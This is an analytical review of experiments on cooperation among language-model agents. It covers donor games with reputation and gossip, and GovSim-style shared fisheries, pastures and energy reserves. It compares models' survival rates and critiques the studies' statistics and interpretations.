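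### What the final score measures

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the average resources that agents hold after the last round. This number grows very steeply with generosity. Suppose everyone always gives everything. In the first round the donors drop to 0 and the recipients rise to 30, an average of 15. From then on the whole stock doubles each time it changes hands, so after 12 rounds the average is

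15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720.

Now suppose everyone always gives the same share f. Let D be what each donor holds before a round and R what each recipient holds. After the round the donor has (1 − f)D and the recipient has R + 2fD, and they swap roles. Starting from 10 each and repeating this 12 times gives:

| Share everyone gives | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 40% | 172 |
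| 50% | 394 |
| 60% | 931 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

A society that always gives half its resources ends with little more than 1% of the maximum. Giving 60% instead more than doubles that amount. Two societies can therefore score very differently on this measure even if one is only modestly more generous than the other.

### Which societies grew generous

On average, Claude's societies grew richer over the generations, Gemini's changed little and GPT-4o's declined. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35% a generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. All five GPT-4o societies declined, though by tiny amounts in absolute terms because they had little to begin with. Several Gemini societies improved for a while and then collapsed.

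Only three of Claude's five societies became cooperative, although Vallinder and Hughes write that Claude "reliably" produces cooperative communities. First-generation agents gave an average of 50, 53 and 54% of their resources in those three societies, and 44 and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society slides into mutual defection if its early generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, because even if early generosity made no difference, the three cooperative societies would have the three highest starting averages one time in ten. Early generosity also does not explain the gap between models, since Claude's best society was not much more generous at the start than Gemini's.

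Claude's agents may also have been better at preventing others from gaining an advantage by giving less. In Claude's best run, the more generous agents tended to survive in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. Vallinder and Hughes describe this effect as quite weak.

The change may also have had little to do with selection. New agents were often more generous than the survivors who advised them in the Claude run, and often less generous in the GPT-4o run. If Claude tends to revise any advice to be more generous and GPT-4o to be less generous, their societies would diverge even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Their experiment had no control without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes one in a different experiment, which shows how far strategies drift on their own.

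### The strategies they wrote

The strategies, especially Claude's, grew longer and more exact. One first-generation Claude agent started by giving 40%, then gave the average of the three donations in the chain, but never less than 10% or more than 70%. A tenth-generation agent started with 62%, then gave a weighted average of the three donations (76% for the recipient's last donation, 19% for the one before it and 5% for the earliest) plus 19 percentage points. A separate formula reduced the gift to anyone who had given less than 24%, but even a recipient who had given nothing would get a quarter of the donor's resources.

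This strategy uses information about the recipient's partner, but it does not account for justified punishment. If A gave little to B because B was stingy, B's stinginess should count in A's favour, but here it counts against A because B's low donation pulls down the average. The other late Claude strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print average the chain in the same way. They look like image scoring with a rough estimate of how generous the whole society is.

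GPT-4o's strategies became stingier. One tenth-generation agent opened with 6%, gave 7 points more if anyone in the chain had donated over 50% and 4 points less if anyone had donated under 25%, and never gave more than 42%. If everyone followed this rule, nobody could donate enough to trigger the 7-point increase. Gemini's agents wrote of "moderate" donations and a "dynamic forgiveness factor" without giving numbers, which leaves each donor to decide what those terms mean.

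A test with less information supports the interpretation that Claude's strategies estimate how generous a recipient is in general. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, Claude's societies still became more cooperative, though by less, and Gemini's small improvement disappeared. The longer chain of past donations evidently helped Claude but wasn't essential. By contrast, Tewolde and colleagues found that reputation recovered 32% of the possible gain from cooperation when players saw only their partner's past and 23% when they also saw the past of that partner's partners, compared with 59% for repeated meetings. In the donor game, changing the value of a gift made less difference, and all three models behaved much as before whether recipients got 1.5 or 3 times what donors gave up.

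### Paying to punish

In another version, donors could also spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. In experiments with people, such costly punishment can support cooperation. Claude's societies did somewhat better with this option, and more of them improved over the generations. GPT-4o's societies hardly changed. Gemini's societies became much poorer because their agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, compared with 1.65% for GPT-4o and 0.06% for Claude.

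Claude's punishment rate of 0.06% comes to about four punishments in all, since six pairs playing 12 rounds twice in each of 10 generations have 1,440 encounters, or 7,200 over five runs. So few punishments can hardly explain the improvement. The threat of punishment might explain it, since every agent's prompt included a reminder that others could punish it. The improvement might also be due to chance, given how much Claude's societies varied without any punishment.

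### What the ranking says about capability

Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked above GPT-4o in cooperation, although it was a small, cheap model and GPT-4o, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was among the strongest of its time. If capability produced cooperation, Gemini should have come last. A run cost $0.09 with Gemini, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $10.21 with Claude.

A more capable agent should not necessarily give more in this game. Survival depends on rank, and a donor who gives away 10 units makes a rival 20 units richer. Giving makes sense only if others reward it, and agents who start by giving 6% barely do. Low giving by tenth-generation GPT-4o agents may therefore reflect an accurate understanding of their society.

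The experiment ranked whole societies, and the ranking may not hold for individual agents. Every agent in a society ran on the same model, so a generous Claude agent played only with other Claude agents. Among GPT-4o agents, the same generosity might have left it in the poorer half, which was eliminated before the next generation. Vallinder and Hughes note that mixed populations are far more likely in practice.

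The small number of runs is another weakness. If Claude and GPT-4o had been equally likely to produce a cooperative society, all three cooperative societies would still have been Claude's about one time in 12. The researchers ran ten more societies with Claude but no additional ones with the other models. The pattern across generations is stronger evidence of a real difference between Claude and GPT-4o, since all five GPT-4o societies declined. But that difference could come from training, the wording of the prompt or the way each model edits advice.

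The prompt told agents to finish with as many units as possible. Pal and colleagues found that a similar instruction was enough to stop GPT-4o from opening with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so its low donations may partly reflect how it interprets such a goal. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, and the ranking so far covers only three superseded models under one set of instructions.

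### Gossip among self-interested agents

Vallinder and Hughes gave donors accurate records, but in most real dealings people rely on what others choose to tell them. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore let the agents spread reputations themselves.

They first work out when selfish players would cooperate. If only the recipient learns what the donor did, and the two never meet again, refusing saves c and has no later consequences, so everyone refuses. If all players learn of it, refusing can cost the donor future help. Because roles alternate, a donor in good standing pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again in the one after, and so on. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. The donor's stream of payments is then worth

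−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses and never receives help again gets 0. Giving is at least as good when γ ≥ c/b. This closely resembles the condition for image scoring, except that the weight of the future replaces the chance of knowing a score. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the argument fails if the players know which round is last. Universal refusal is an equilibrium whether or not they know.

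Zhu and colleagues extend the proof to gossip, but the strategy they use has the same problem as image scoring. Recipients truthfully report whether the donor gave, and donors refuse anyone with a bad report. If a donor in good standing meets a known free rider, the donor must refuse, the free rider reports the refusal, and the donor never receives help again. By the formula above, this donor would do better to give. Giving bad reports only for unjustified refusals would fix the problem, and messages in ordinary language can at least express that distinction.

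In the experiments, donors chose simply whether to give. The recipient then picked one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and wrote a short public message about the donor, which everyone could read from then on. The prompt described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and set the discount factor at 0.99. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, dividing them into chat models and reasoning models, and ran each condition five times. When they told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely, the shares of donors who gave were:

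| Model | Group | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

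Gossip raised cooperation in every model, by at least 52 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no less cooperative by nature than chat models, but respond more closely to incentives. Without gossip, all four reasoning models refused to give every time, as the theory predicts. In games with a known number of rounds, where giving never benefits the giver, they mostly refused even with gossip, while some chat models kept giving. Cooperation also generally rose with the discount factor, especially among reasoning models.

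The table supports only part of this conclusion. With gossip, the two groups gave at almost the same average rate, 87% for chat models and 85% for reasoning models. Without gossip, two of the four chat models also refused every time. The grouping is also questionable, because developers usually give the label "Instruct" to models that answer without extended reasoning, and the two models with that label had the lowest rates in their group. In the cleanest comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning on and off, reasoning made no difference without gossip and added 6 points with it. The main evidence that chat models overlook incentives comes from the games of known length and from GPT-4o mini, which also kept cooperating in Payne and Alloui-Cros's very short matches.

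Part of the effect of gossip may also come from the instructions. In the gossip condition, donors read in the prompt that the recipient's message might affect how others treated them later. This describes the rules fairly, but it also draws attention to the consideration that the experiment tests. The agents believed that the game would go on indefinitely, but each made only four decisions as donor, so the results provide little evidence about whether gossip keeps cooperation going for long.

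When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents knew which number meant a good report, and several models did worse even when they knew. Reasoning models mostly criticised donors who refused to give, while chat models mostly described the refusal neutrally. As reports accumulated about a player who always refused, the agents gave it less and less. When two players gave nothing, praised each other and slandered everyone else, agents running on most of the models still finished better off than the pair.

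### How models judge a refusal

Reputation can protect cooperation only if those who judge donors can tell punishment from selfishness. Pires and colleagues tested whether 21 models could make this distinction, using 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. They told each model its own earlier opinion of the recipient and asked whether the donor now deserved a good or a bad reputation.

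Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients, but the models disagreed about refusing them. In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing, which excuses refusing bad recipients. This is some evidence that more capable models take more of the context into account, but there are clear exceptions. Gemma's 27B model was stricter than its 9B one, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet applied very different norms. GPT-4o came close to simple standing with bad recipients, but its norm sustained little cooperation in the simulations because the model sometimes approved of refusing good recipients.

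The models' judgements also shifted with the instructions. When Pires and colleagues told four models to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, although simple standing sustains more cooperation when everyone shares the same opinions.

Later models have not clearly continued the trend towards excusing justified refusals. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge players in a three-person public goods game. By default, both models came close to image scoring. They show mathematically that the most robust norms in this game require a good player to contribute when both other players are in good standing and to hold back when exactly one is not. Even after the models were told how reputation sustains cooperation, they approved of holding back in the second case less than half the time. This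 game is harder to judge than a simple gift because holding back also hurts the innocent player. The result therefore does not show that GPT-5 would judge a donor game worse than its predecessors would.

Judging others well is also different from acting on their reputations. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five small open models play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against strangers with a public score. The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the two ordinary models 37 points more often. Telling the models that future opponents would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 points among the ordinary ones. The reasoning models were therefore more sensitive to reputation, but not simply because they calculated their own advantage better. Defecting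 always earns more in this game, yet with no information about the stranger's reputation they cooperated 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary models.

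## Simulated fisheries and other shared resources

An agent that draws on a shared stock affects everyone else who uses it, whereas a donor's choice affects one recipient at a time. The amount the agent takes also helps determine how much will be available next month. To preserve the stock, the group has to work out how much it can safely take and then show restraint. A group of language models that destroys its resource may have done so out of greed or because it never calculated the safe amount.

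### Five fishermen and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which many later experiments adapt. Five agents running on the same model play fishermen who share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, from 0 to 100 tons. If the agents together ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random, among those who still want more. Everyone then learns what the others caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The run lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tons, in which case the fishery collapses and the run ends early.

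According to the prompt, each ton earns $1,000 and each fisherman wants to optimise his income over many months. The prompt omits the number of months, which rules out backward induction.

The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock at least as large as this month's. If the stock is h and the agents catch x, next month's stock is 2(h − x), which is at least h when

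x ≤ h/2.

From a full lake the group can take 50 tons a month for ever, or 10 tons per agent. If each agent tries to take 12, the lake is empty by the third month:

| Month | Stock at the start | Total catch | Fish left | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 (60 requested) | 0 | 0 |

Each agent ends with 32 tons of fish. Each would have had 120 tons after a year by catching 10 tons a month, or 20 tons if the agents had emptied the lake in the first month.

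Piatti and colleagues report the survival rate, which is the share of runs in which the stock lasts all 12 months. They also report efficiency, the total catch divided by the 600 tons that a full lake can yield in a year. A group that catches all the fish immediately has an efficiency of 16.7%.

Even a selfish agent can gain more from restraint than from emptying the lake. If four agents ask for 10 tons each and the fifth asks for everything, the fifth gets about 60 tons and no fish remain. Restraint would have brought it 10 tons a month, for an expected total of 10/(1 − δ) tons if the fishing continues each month with probability δ. Taking everything is better only if δ is below 5/6, meaning the agent expects to fish for less than six months. A subtler temptation is to take 14 tons and count on the other four to cut back to 9 each. If the others are about to empty the lake anyway, an agent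 gets 10 tons by asking for 10 and 20 tons by asking for everything. Mutual restraint and mutual overfishing can therefore both be stable, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

*Kant-Q* (2026) confirms that patience can be enough to sustain the fishery. It describes simple programs, with no language model, that learned to fish the lake by trial and error and weighted each month 0.9 times as much as the month before, which is above 5/6. The fish lasted all 12 months, and the programs caught an average of 113 tons each, though some caught much more than others.

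### Which models kept the resource alive

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models by their own count, although their list has 16. They used three settings with identical arithmetic. In the second, shepherds decide how many flocks to send to a common pasture, and in the third, factory owners decide how much to produce beside a river that their production pollutes. Each model played each setting five times, which makes 15 runs per model:

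| Model | Survival rate | Fishery | Pasture | River | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 110B | 20.0% | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3.9 |
| The other 11 | 0% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

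Seven of the other 11 models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, exhausted the resource in the first month of every run. Piatti and colleagues conclude that only the largest and most powerful models ever reach a sustainable outcome. The gap between the best and worst models is too wide to be luck, so capability clearly mattered. The differences among the top models are too small to mean much, with GPT-4o surviving in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven and GPT-4 Turbo in six.

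The models also ranked differently across settings. GPT-4 Turbo preserved the lake in all five runs, with a nearly perfect catch of 109 tons per agent, but its pasture lasted only two months each time. Claude 3 Opus preserved the pasture in four of five runs but lost the river in the first month of all five. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to track only fish, whereas the other settings involve two quantities, such as sheep and grass. That explanation fits the results for GPT-4 Turbo but not for Claude 3 Opus, which did better with the pasture than with the lake. A fixed degree of greed does not explain either model's results, since the same harvest was worth the same amount in every setting.

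Agents can also keep a fishery from collapsing without managing it well. GPT-4o preserved the fish stock in every run but caught only 71 tons per agent, about 6 a month, when it could have caught 10 a month.

### Group discussion and a greedy newcomer

To test whether discussion mattered, Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models with survival rates above 10%. Without discussion, the share of harvests above the sustainable level rose by about 21 percentage points. They describe communication as critical for cooperation, but its effect on survival was less clear. The resource lasted about a month less on average without discussion, a difference small enough to be chance. The lake lasted at least as long without discussion for all four models, and longer for two of them. But GPT-4o's river lasted 9.2 months with discussion and 2.4 without.

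GPT-4 Turbo classified about 62% of the agents' messages as negotiation and nearly all the rest as sharing information or proposing solutions. In about 1% of messages, an agent punished someone or excused an overly large catch. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level.

Discussion could not have kept the weaker models from depleting the fishery, because the first harvest comes before the first conversation. If five copies of a model each take 20 tons in January, no fish are left by the time they can talk.

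Piatti and colleagues also tested how well an established group copes with a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined, with instructions to make money and not to care whether any fish were left. Five of 15 runs survived, compared with eight of 15 ordinary runs. That difference could be chance, but the average catch also fell by almost half. All five fisheries survived. In one that Piatti and colleagues describe, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it. All the pastures and rivers collapsed, the pastures after an average of 4.4 months and the rivers after 3.4, so in most cases almost as soon as the newcomer arrived. The original four had even been told to care about their village and its people, unlike the agents in the ordinary runs.

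### Poor foresight or greed?

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out how their harvests would affect the resource over time. They tested this explanation with four sets of 150 short problems. In the first set, the models had to predict how much would be left next month if everyone took a given amount. In the second, they had to say how much they would take themselves. In the last two, they had to find the largest catch per person that would not shrink the stock, once with the assumption that everyone catches the same amount and once without it.

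Scores on all four predicted how long a model's resource lasted. Piatti and colleagues emphasise the version that doesn't tell the model to assume everyone catches the same amount. They interpret it as a test of forming beliefs about other agents, and report a correlation of 0.83 with survival time. That figure appears to be the share of variance explained, which their detailed results put at 0.82, in which case the correlation would be about 0.9. But the test requires little insight into other minds, because the model can work out what each fisherman can catch just by supposing that they all catch the same. Larger models also did better on almost everything, so it is unclear from the correlation which skill made the difference. The best predictor, at 0.92, was how much the model said it would take, but answering that is practically the same as making the first move of the game. Even the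 best model gave a sustainable answer only 30% of the time.

The results for Llama 3 70B are more informative than the correlations, because the model could calculate the sustainable limit but didn't do so when deciding how much to take. When told that everyone catches the same amount, it calculated the limit correctly in at least 97% of problems in every setting. When asked only how much it would take, it chose a sustainable amount in at most 4% of cases, and it exhausted the resource in the first month of all 15 runs.

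In a further experiment, Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where asking "what if everybody did that?" is called universalization. With this addition, resources lasted four months longer on average. Llama 3 70B preserved the lake and the river in every run, though it still lost the pasture in the first month. Claude 3 Haiku, which had previously lost the lake in every run, now preserved it in every run.

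The sentence prompts the agents to think about everyone's behaviour, but it also gives them the limit they would otherwise have to calculate. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses its own version of GovSim, calls the sentence a hint and removes it. GPT-4o agents caught 117 tons each with the hint and 71 without it. This suggests that the limit mattered more than the moral appeal, since an appeal to conscience should not have made an overcautious model fish more, but telling it the limit would.

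Most of the 2024 failures therefore look like failures to plan, because many of the models that had been depleting the lake's fish followed the hint, and a model trying to take as much as possible would have ignored it. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether the successful models were generous. The prompt asked for long-run income, and a selfish agent that plans well would also leave enough fish to breed.

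### Repeating the fishery

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery simulation with eight of the original models and four others, running each model three times. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, one of the added models, kept the fish stock from collapsing for 12 months in every run. The other nine models, all smaller or older, depleted it within two months. This confirms the original result for the fishery. However, Curvo and colleagues did not repeat the pasture or river simulations, where GPT-4 Turbo had done badly, and they left out the Claude models because of cost.

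The results for GPT-4o mini suggest what the weaker models were doing. In all three runs, its agents caught exactly 20 tons each in the first month, which emptied the lake. They seem to have divided all the fish fairly among themselves, instead of dividing only the amount that would grow back. With the hint, they took 10 tons each every month and reached the maximum of 120.

Curvo and colleagues then mixed models in the same lake:

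| Group | Runs survived | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o mini | 3 of 3 | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o mini | 1 of 3 | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o mini | 0 of 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o mini | 0 of 3 | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4 Turbo, 1 GPT-4o mini | 0 of 3 | 3.7 |

In one conversation, a DeepSeek-V3 agent pointed out that a GPT-4o mini agent had caught more than the others and proposed a limit of 10 tons. The GPT-4o mini agent replied that it had taken 20 tons to get ahead, and promised to keep to 10 if the others did. This reply is weak evidence of greed, because a model's account of a past choice may not reflect why it made that choice. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can teach weaker ones restraint, but the lesson comes only after the first harvest. If one agent takes 20 tons and four take 10, the lake recovers to 80 tons, and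 the group must then cut its total catch to 40 tons or let the stock shrink again.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. GPT-4 Turbo managed the lake perfectly among copies of itself, but when one GPT-4o mini agent joined four GPT-4 Turbo agents, the group failed to sustain it. With three runs, the comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is rough, but a model that succeeds in self-play evidently won't always succeed in a group with other models.

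In another variation, the agents shared a house that filled with trash, and each had to spend time removing it. Eight of the 11 models tested kept the house habitable in every run, including several that had depleted the lake immediately. Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion as an explanation, meaning people's tendency to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They add that models may have learned from their training data that housemates share chores. A simpler explanation may be that the models divide all the fish or all the trash equally, which would empty the lake but clean the house. This rule would produce both results without any change in how cooperative the models are. Translating the fishery prompt into Japanese changed little. GPT-4o's lake lasted 11 months instead of 12, and the lakes of the other two models tested lasted as long as before.

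### Newer models in the same lake

The 2024 ranking has been only partly updated. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran the GovSim fishery with eight later models, most of them small or mid-priced. Rehm added one rule: every agent needs 7 tons a month and starves if its catch and savings fall short. In half of the runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each model played five runs of each kind:

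| Model | Lake survived, no laws | Lake survived and nobody starved, no laws | Lake survived and nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
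| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Even without laws, the lake survived in 29 of 40 runs. Small models no longer routinely fail, and Rehm reports that hardly any agent now takes more by itself than the whole group can sustainably catch. But the extra rule may have made the problem easier, because the prompt now contains a safe number. If each of the five agents catches only the 7 tons it needs, the group takes 35 tons, well below the limit of 50. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents evidently used this number, since their efficiency was exactly 70% (35 of 50 tons) in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse partly because it fished much closer to the limit, with an average efficiency of 92%, which left less room for error.

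Mistral Large 3 failed in the opposite way to the models of 2024. Its agents never overfished and the lake survived every run, but on average more than three of the five agents starved because they caught too little. These runs would count as successes if scored only on whether the lake survived.

With laws, the lake survived and nobody starved in 75% of runs, up from 52.5% without them. The improvement is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, and its lakes lasted only 2.6 months on average without laws, so its agents were capable of restraint but needed a binding rule.

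Rehm also made the lake shrink until it could yield only 28 tons a month, less than the 35 its five agents needed. Laws then hardly helped, and only one of 40 runs ended without starvation. When the same models could reason at length before proposing laws and making decisions, 11 runs did. Extended reasoning therefore helped here, although other experiments have found that reasoning models contribute less to common funds. All 11 groups succeeded by expelling members, which Rehm does not count as starvation. The benefit also varied by model. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano each went from no successes to three in five runs, while Qwen 3.5 Flash's lake lasted 2.8 months with extended reasoning and 10.4 without. Giving groups a common fund of 100 tons at the start also prevented starvation in 11 runs, and all five members stayed in ten of them.

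Agents often proposed expelling someone but seldom voted for it. Rehm put the same law to the models repeatedly, and 8% of votes approved it when the ballot showed who would be removed immediately. Approval rose to 55% when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it. In a separate test under severe scarcity, 34% of votes accepted the voter's own removal. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

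### When one player can take everything

In GovSim, all five agents have the same powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) compares a group of equals with one in which a single agent moves last and can take whatever is left. Four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. After each round the remaining money doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. The agents cannot talk, and they know how many rounds are left. In the equal version, each may take up to $30 a round, in steps of $3. An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves.

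An agent that takes another $3 therefore gains 1 point but loses 0.75 because the pool shrinks, a net gain of 0.25, while each of the other three agents loses 0.75. This is a milder social dilemma than the fishery, where fish left in the lake earn the agents nothing until somebody catches them. GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini preserved the pool in all five runs, while OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini did so in two. GPT-4o mini had emptied every lake in the fishery in the first month, but under these rules it preserved the pool without discussion or a hint.

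The survivors did not necessarily cooperate to the end. Llama 3.3 70B's groups earned exactly 920 points. Four agents who take $15 each earn 80 points a round between them, and if they take $30 each in the last round they earn 40, which gives

11 × 80 + 40 = 920.

GPT-5's groups earned about 925. In both cases, agents took more than their sustainable share in one decision out of 12, which also suggests they did so only in the final round. GPT-5 had likewise defected only in the last round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round prisoner's dilemmas.

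Most pools collapsed when one agent, the "king", moved last and could take any amount. GPT-4o preserved all five of its pools and o3 preserved two, but GPT-5's pools lasted 3.8 rounds on average and GPT-4o mini's lasted only one. GPT-4o mini's king took 96% of what the others had left in the pool. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini played much the same when Borah replaced the titles with neutral letters, so the result did not depend on the word "king".

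Ignorance is a poor explanation for this overuse. In separate tests, GPT-4o mini named a sustainable amount every time, and all six models in the main comparison recognised in at least 92% of questions that sustained use earns more over several rounds than taking everything at once. Overuse did not serve the king's interests either, since GPT-4o mini's four agents together earned 42 points in this version, compared with 1,032 when they had equal powers. The model could answer the question in a test but did not act on the answer, as with Llama 3 70B in the fishery. But unlike Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini showed restraint when it had no special power, so its failure depended on the role as well as on its ability to plan.

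Borah compares the kings with 19 people who held the same position in an earlier laboratory experiment. The people took $18.16 on average. In their first round, GPT-4o took $17.40, GPT-5 $25.80 and GPT-4o mini $72.60. The people played only once and had no future income to protect, whereas the models had 11 more rounds, so GPT-4o was less patient than its similar figure suggests.

### A shared energy reserve

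A lake whose fish double each month can recover from one bad harvest as long as enough fish remain. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used a resource whose growth slows as it empties, and calculated what patient players would have done with it. Four copies of a model each run a household that generates more electricity than it needs by day and less at night. A household can store its surplus in its own battery, give some to a shared reserve, cut its flexible use or draw on the reserve. If the reserve runs short, the household buys from the grid. Each agent is prompted to keep its own household supplied. The agents cannot talk to each other or see what the others have taken, and they don't know that the run ends after 24 rounds.

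The reserve holds up to 60 kWh. If it contains S, it regrows each day by

rS(1 − S/60).

Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full, at 15r kWh, and stops when it is empty. The four households together need 11 kWh a night beyond what they generate. By changing only r, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the fastest regrowth from 13.75 kWh, which is more than enough, to 9.17 kWh, which is too little. They measured overuse as how far the reserve fell below half its capacity, averaged over the run, on a scale from 0 (never below half) to 1 (always empty). Heavy use also shrinks the capacity somewhat, and the measure accounts for that.

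They compared the models with two sets of calculated players. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to maximise their combined benefit. In the second, each household maximises only its own. The result depends on the discount factor, shown here as a weight:

| Players | Regrowth up to 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
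| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Planner, weight 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish households, weight 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish households, weight 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

All three models sustained the reserve when it could meet their needs and overused it when it could not. At the lowest regrowth, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. The planner's result shows this was avoidable. The shortfall was 11 − 9.17 = 1.83 kWh a night, so the households could have held the reserve roughly steady if each had used about 0.46 kWh less than the 10 kWh it needed.

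Even selfish households preserve the reserve with a weight of 0.95, but with a weight of 0.90 they drain it about as much as Grok-4.3 did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore describe the models as behaving like impatient optimisers, though they note that this describes the outcome and not the models' reasoning. Poor planning, a partial grasp of how the reserve regrows and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same decline. The agents had no way to agree on a limit, and a household that cut its use could not be sure that the other three would not take what it had left.

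Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also call the overuse self-defeating, which is harder to establish within 24 rounds. At the lowest regrowth, the four households together bought 17 kWh from the grid with GPT-5.4-mini, 28 with Grok-4.3 and 40 with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Holding the reserve steady would have meant giving up about 1.83 × 24 = 44 kWh of use. The benchmark treats a unit of lost use as half as bad as a unit from the grid, so restraint would have been as bad as buying 22 kWh. The models also cut some of their use, so their full losses were larger than their grid purchases. Much of the case for restraint depends on what happens after round 24, because an empty reserve no longer regrows. The benchmark players looked ahead without limit, but nobody told the models how far ahead to look or how to weigh lost use against grid purchases.

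More reasoning helped only one of the three models. At the lowest regrowth setting, greater reasoning effort reduced Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's overuse from 0.46 to 0.10. Overuse hardly changed for Grok-4.3 and rose from 0.39 to 0.46 for GPT-5.4-mini, though that rise could be due to chance.

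## When reasoning and memory reduce cooperation

Extended reasoning helped some groups survive on a shrinking lake, and it cut one model's overuse of a shared energy reserve. In other experiments, models that reasoned longer or saw more of the past cooperated less. Most of these experiments compare a reasoning model with a different model that answers directly, so the two also differ in training. Only a few vary the amount of reasoning in a single model, and their results are much less consistent.

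### Giving in a single round

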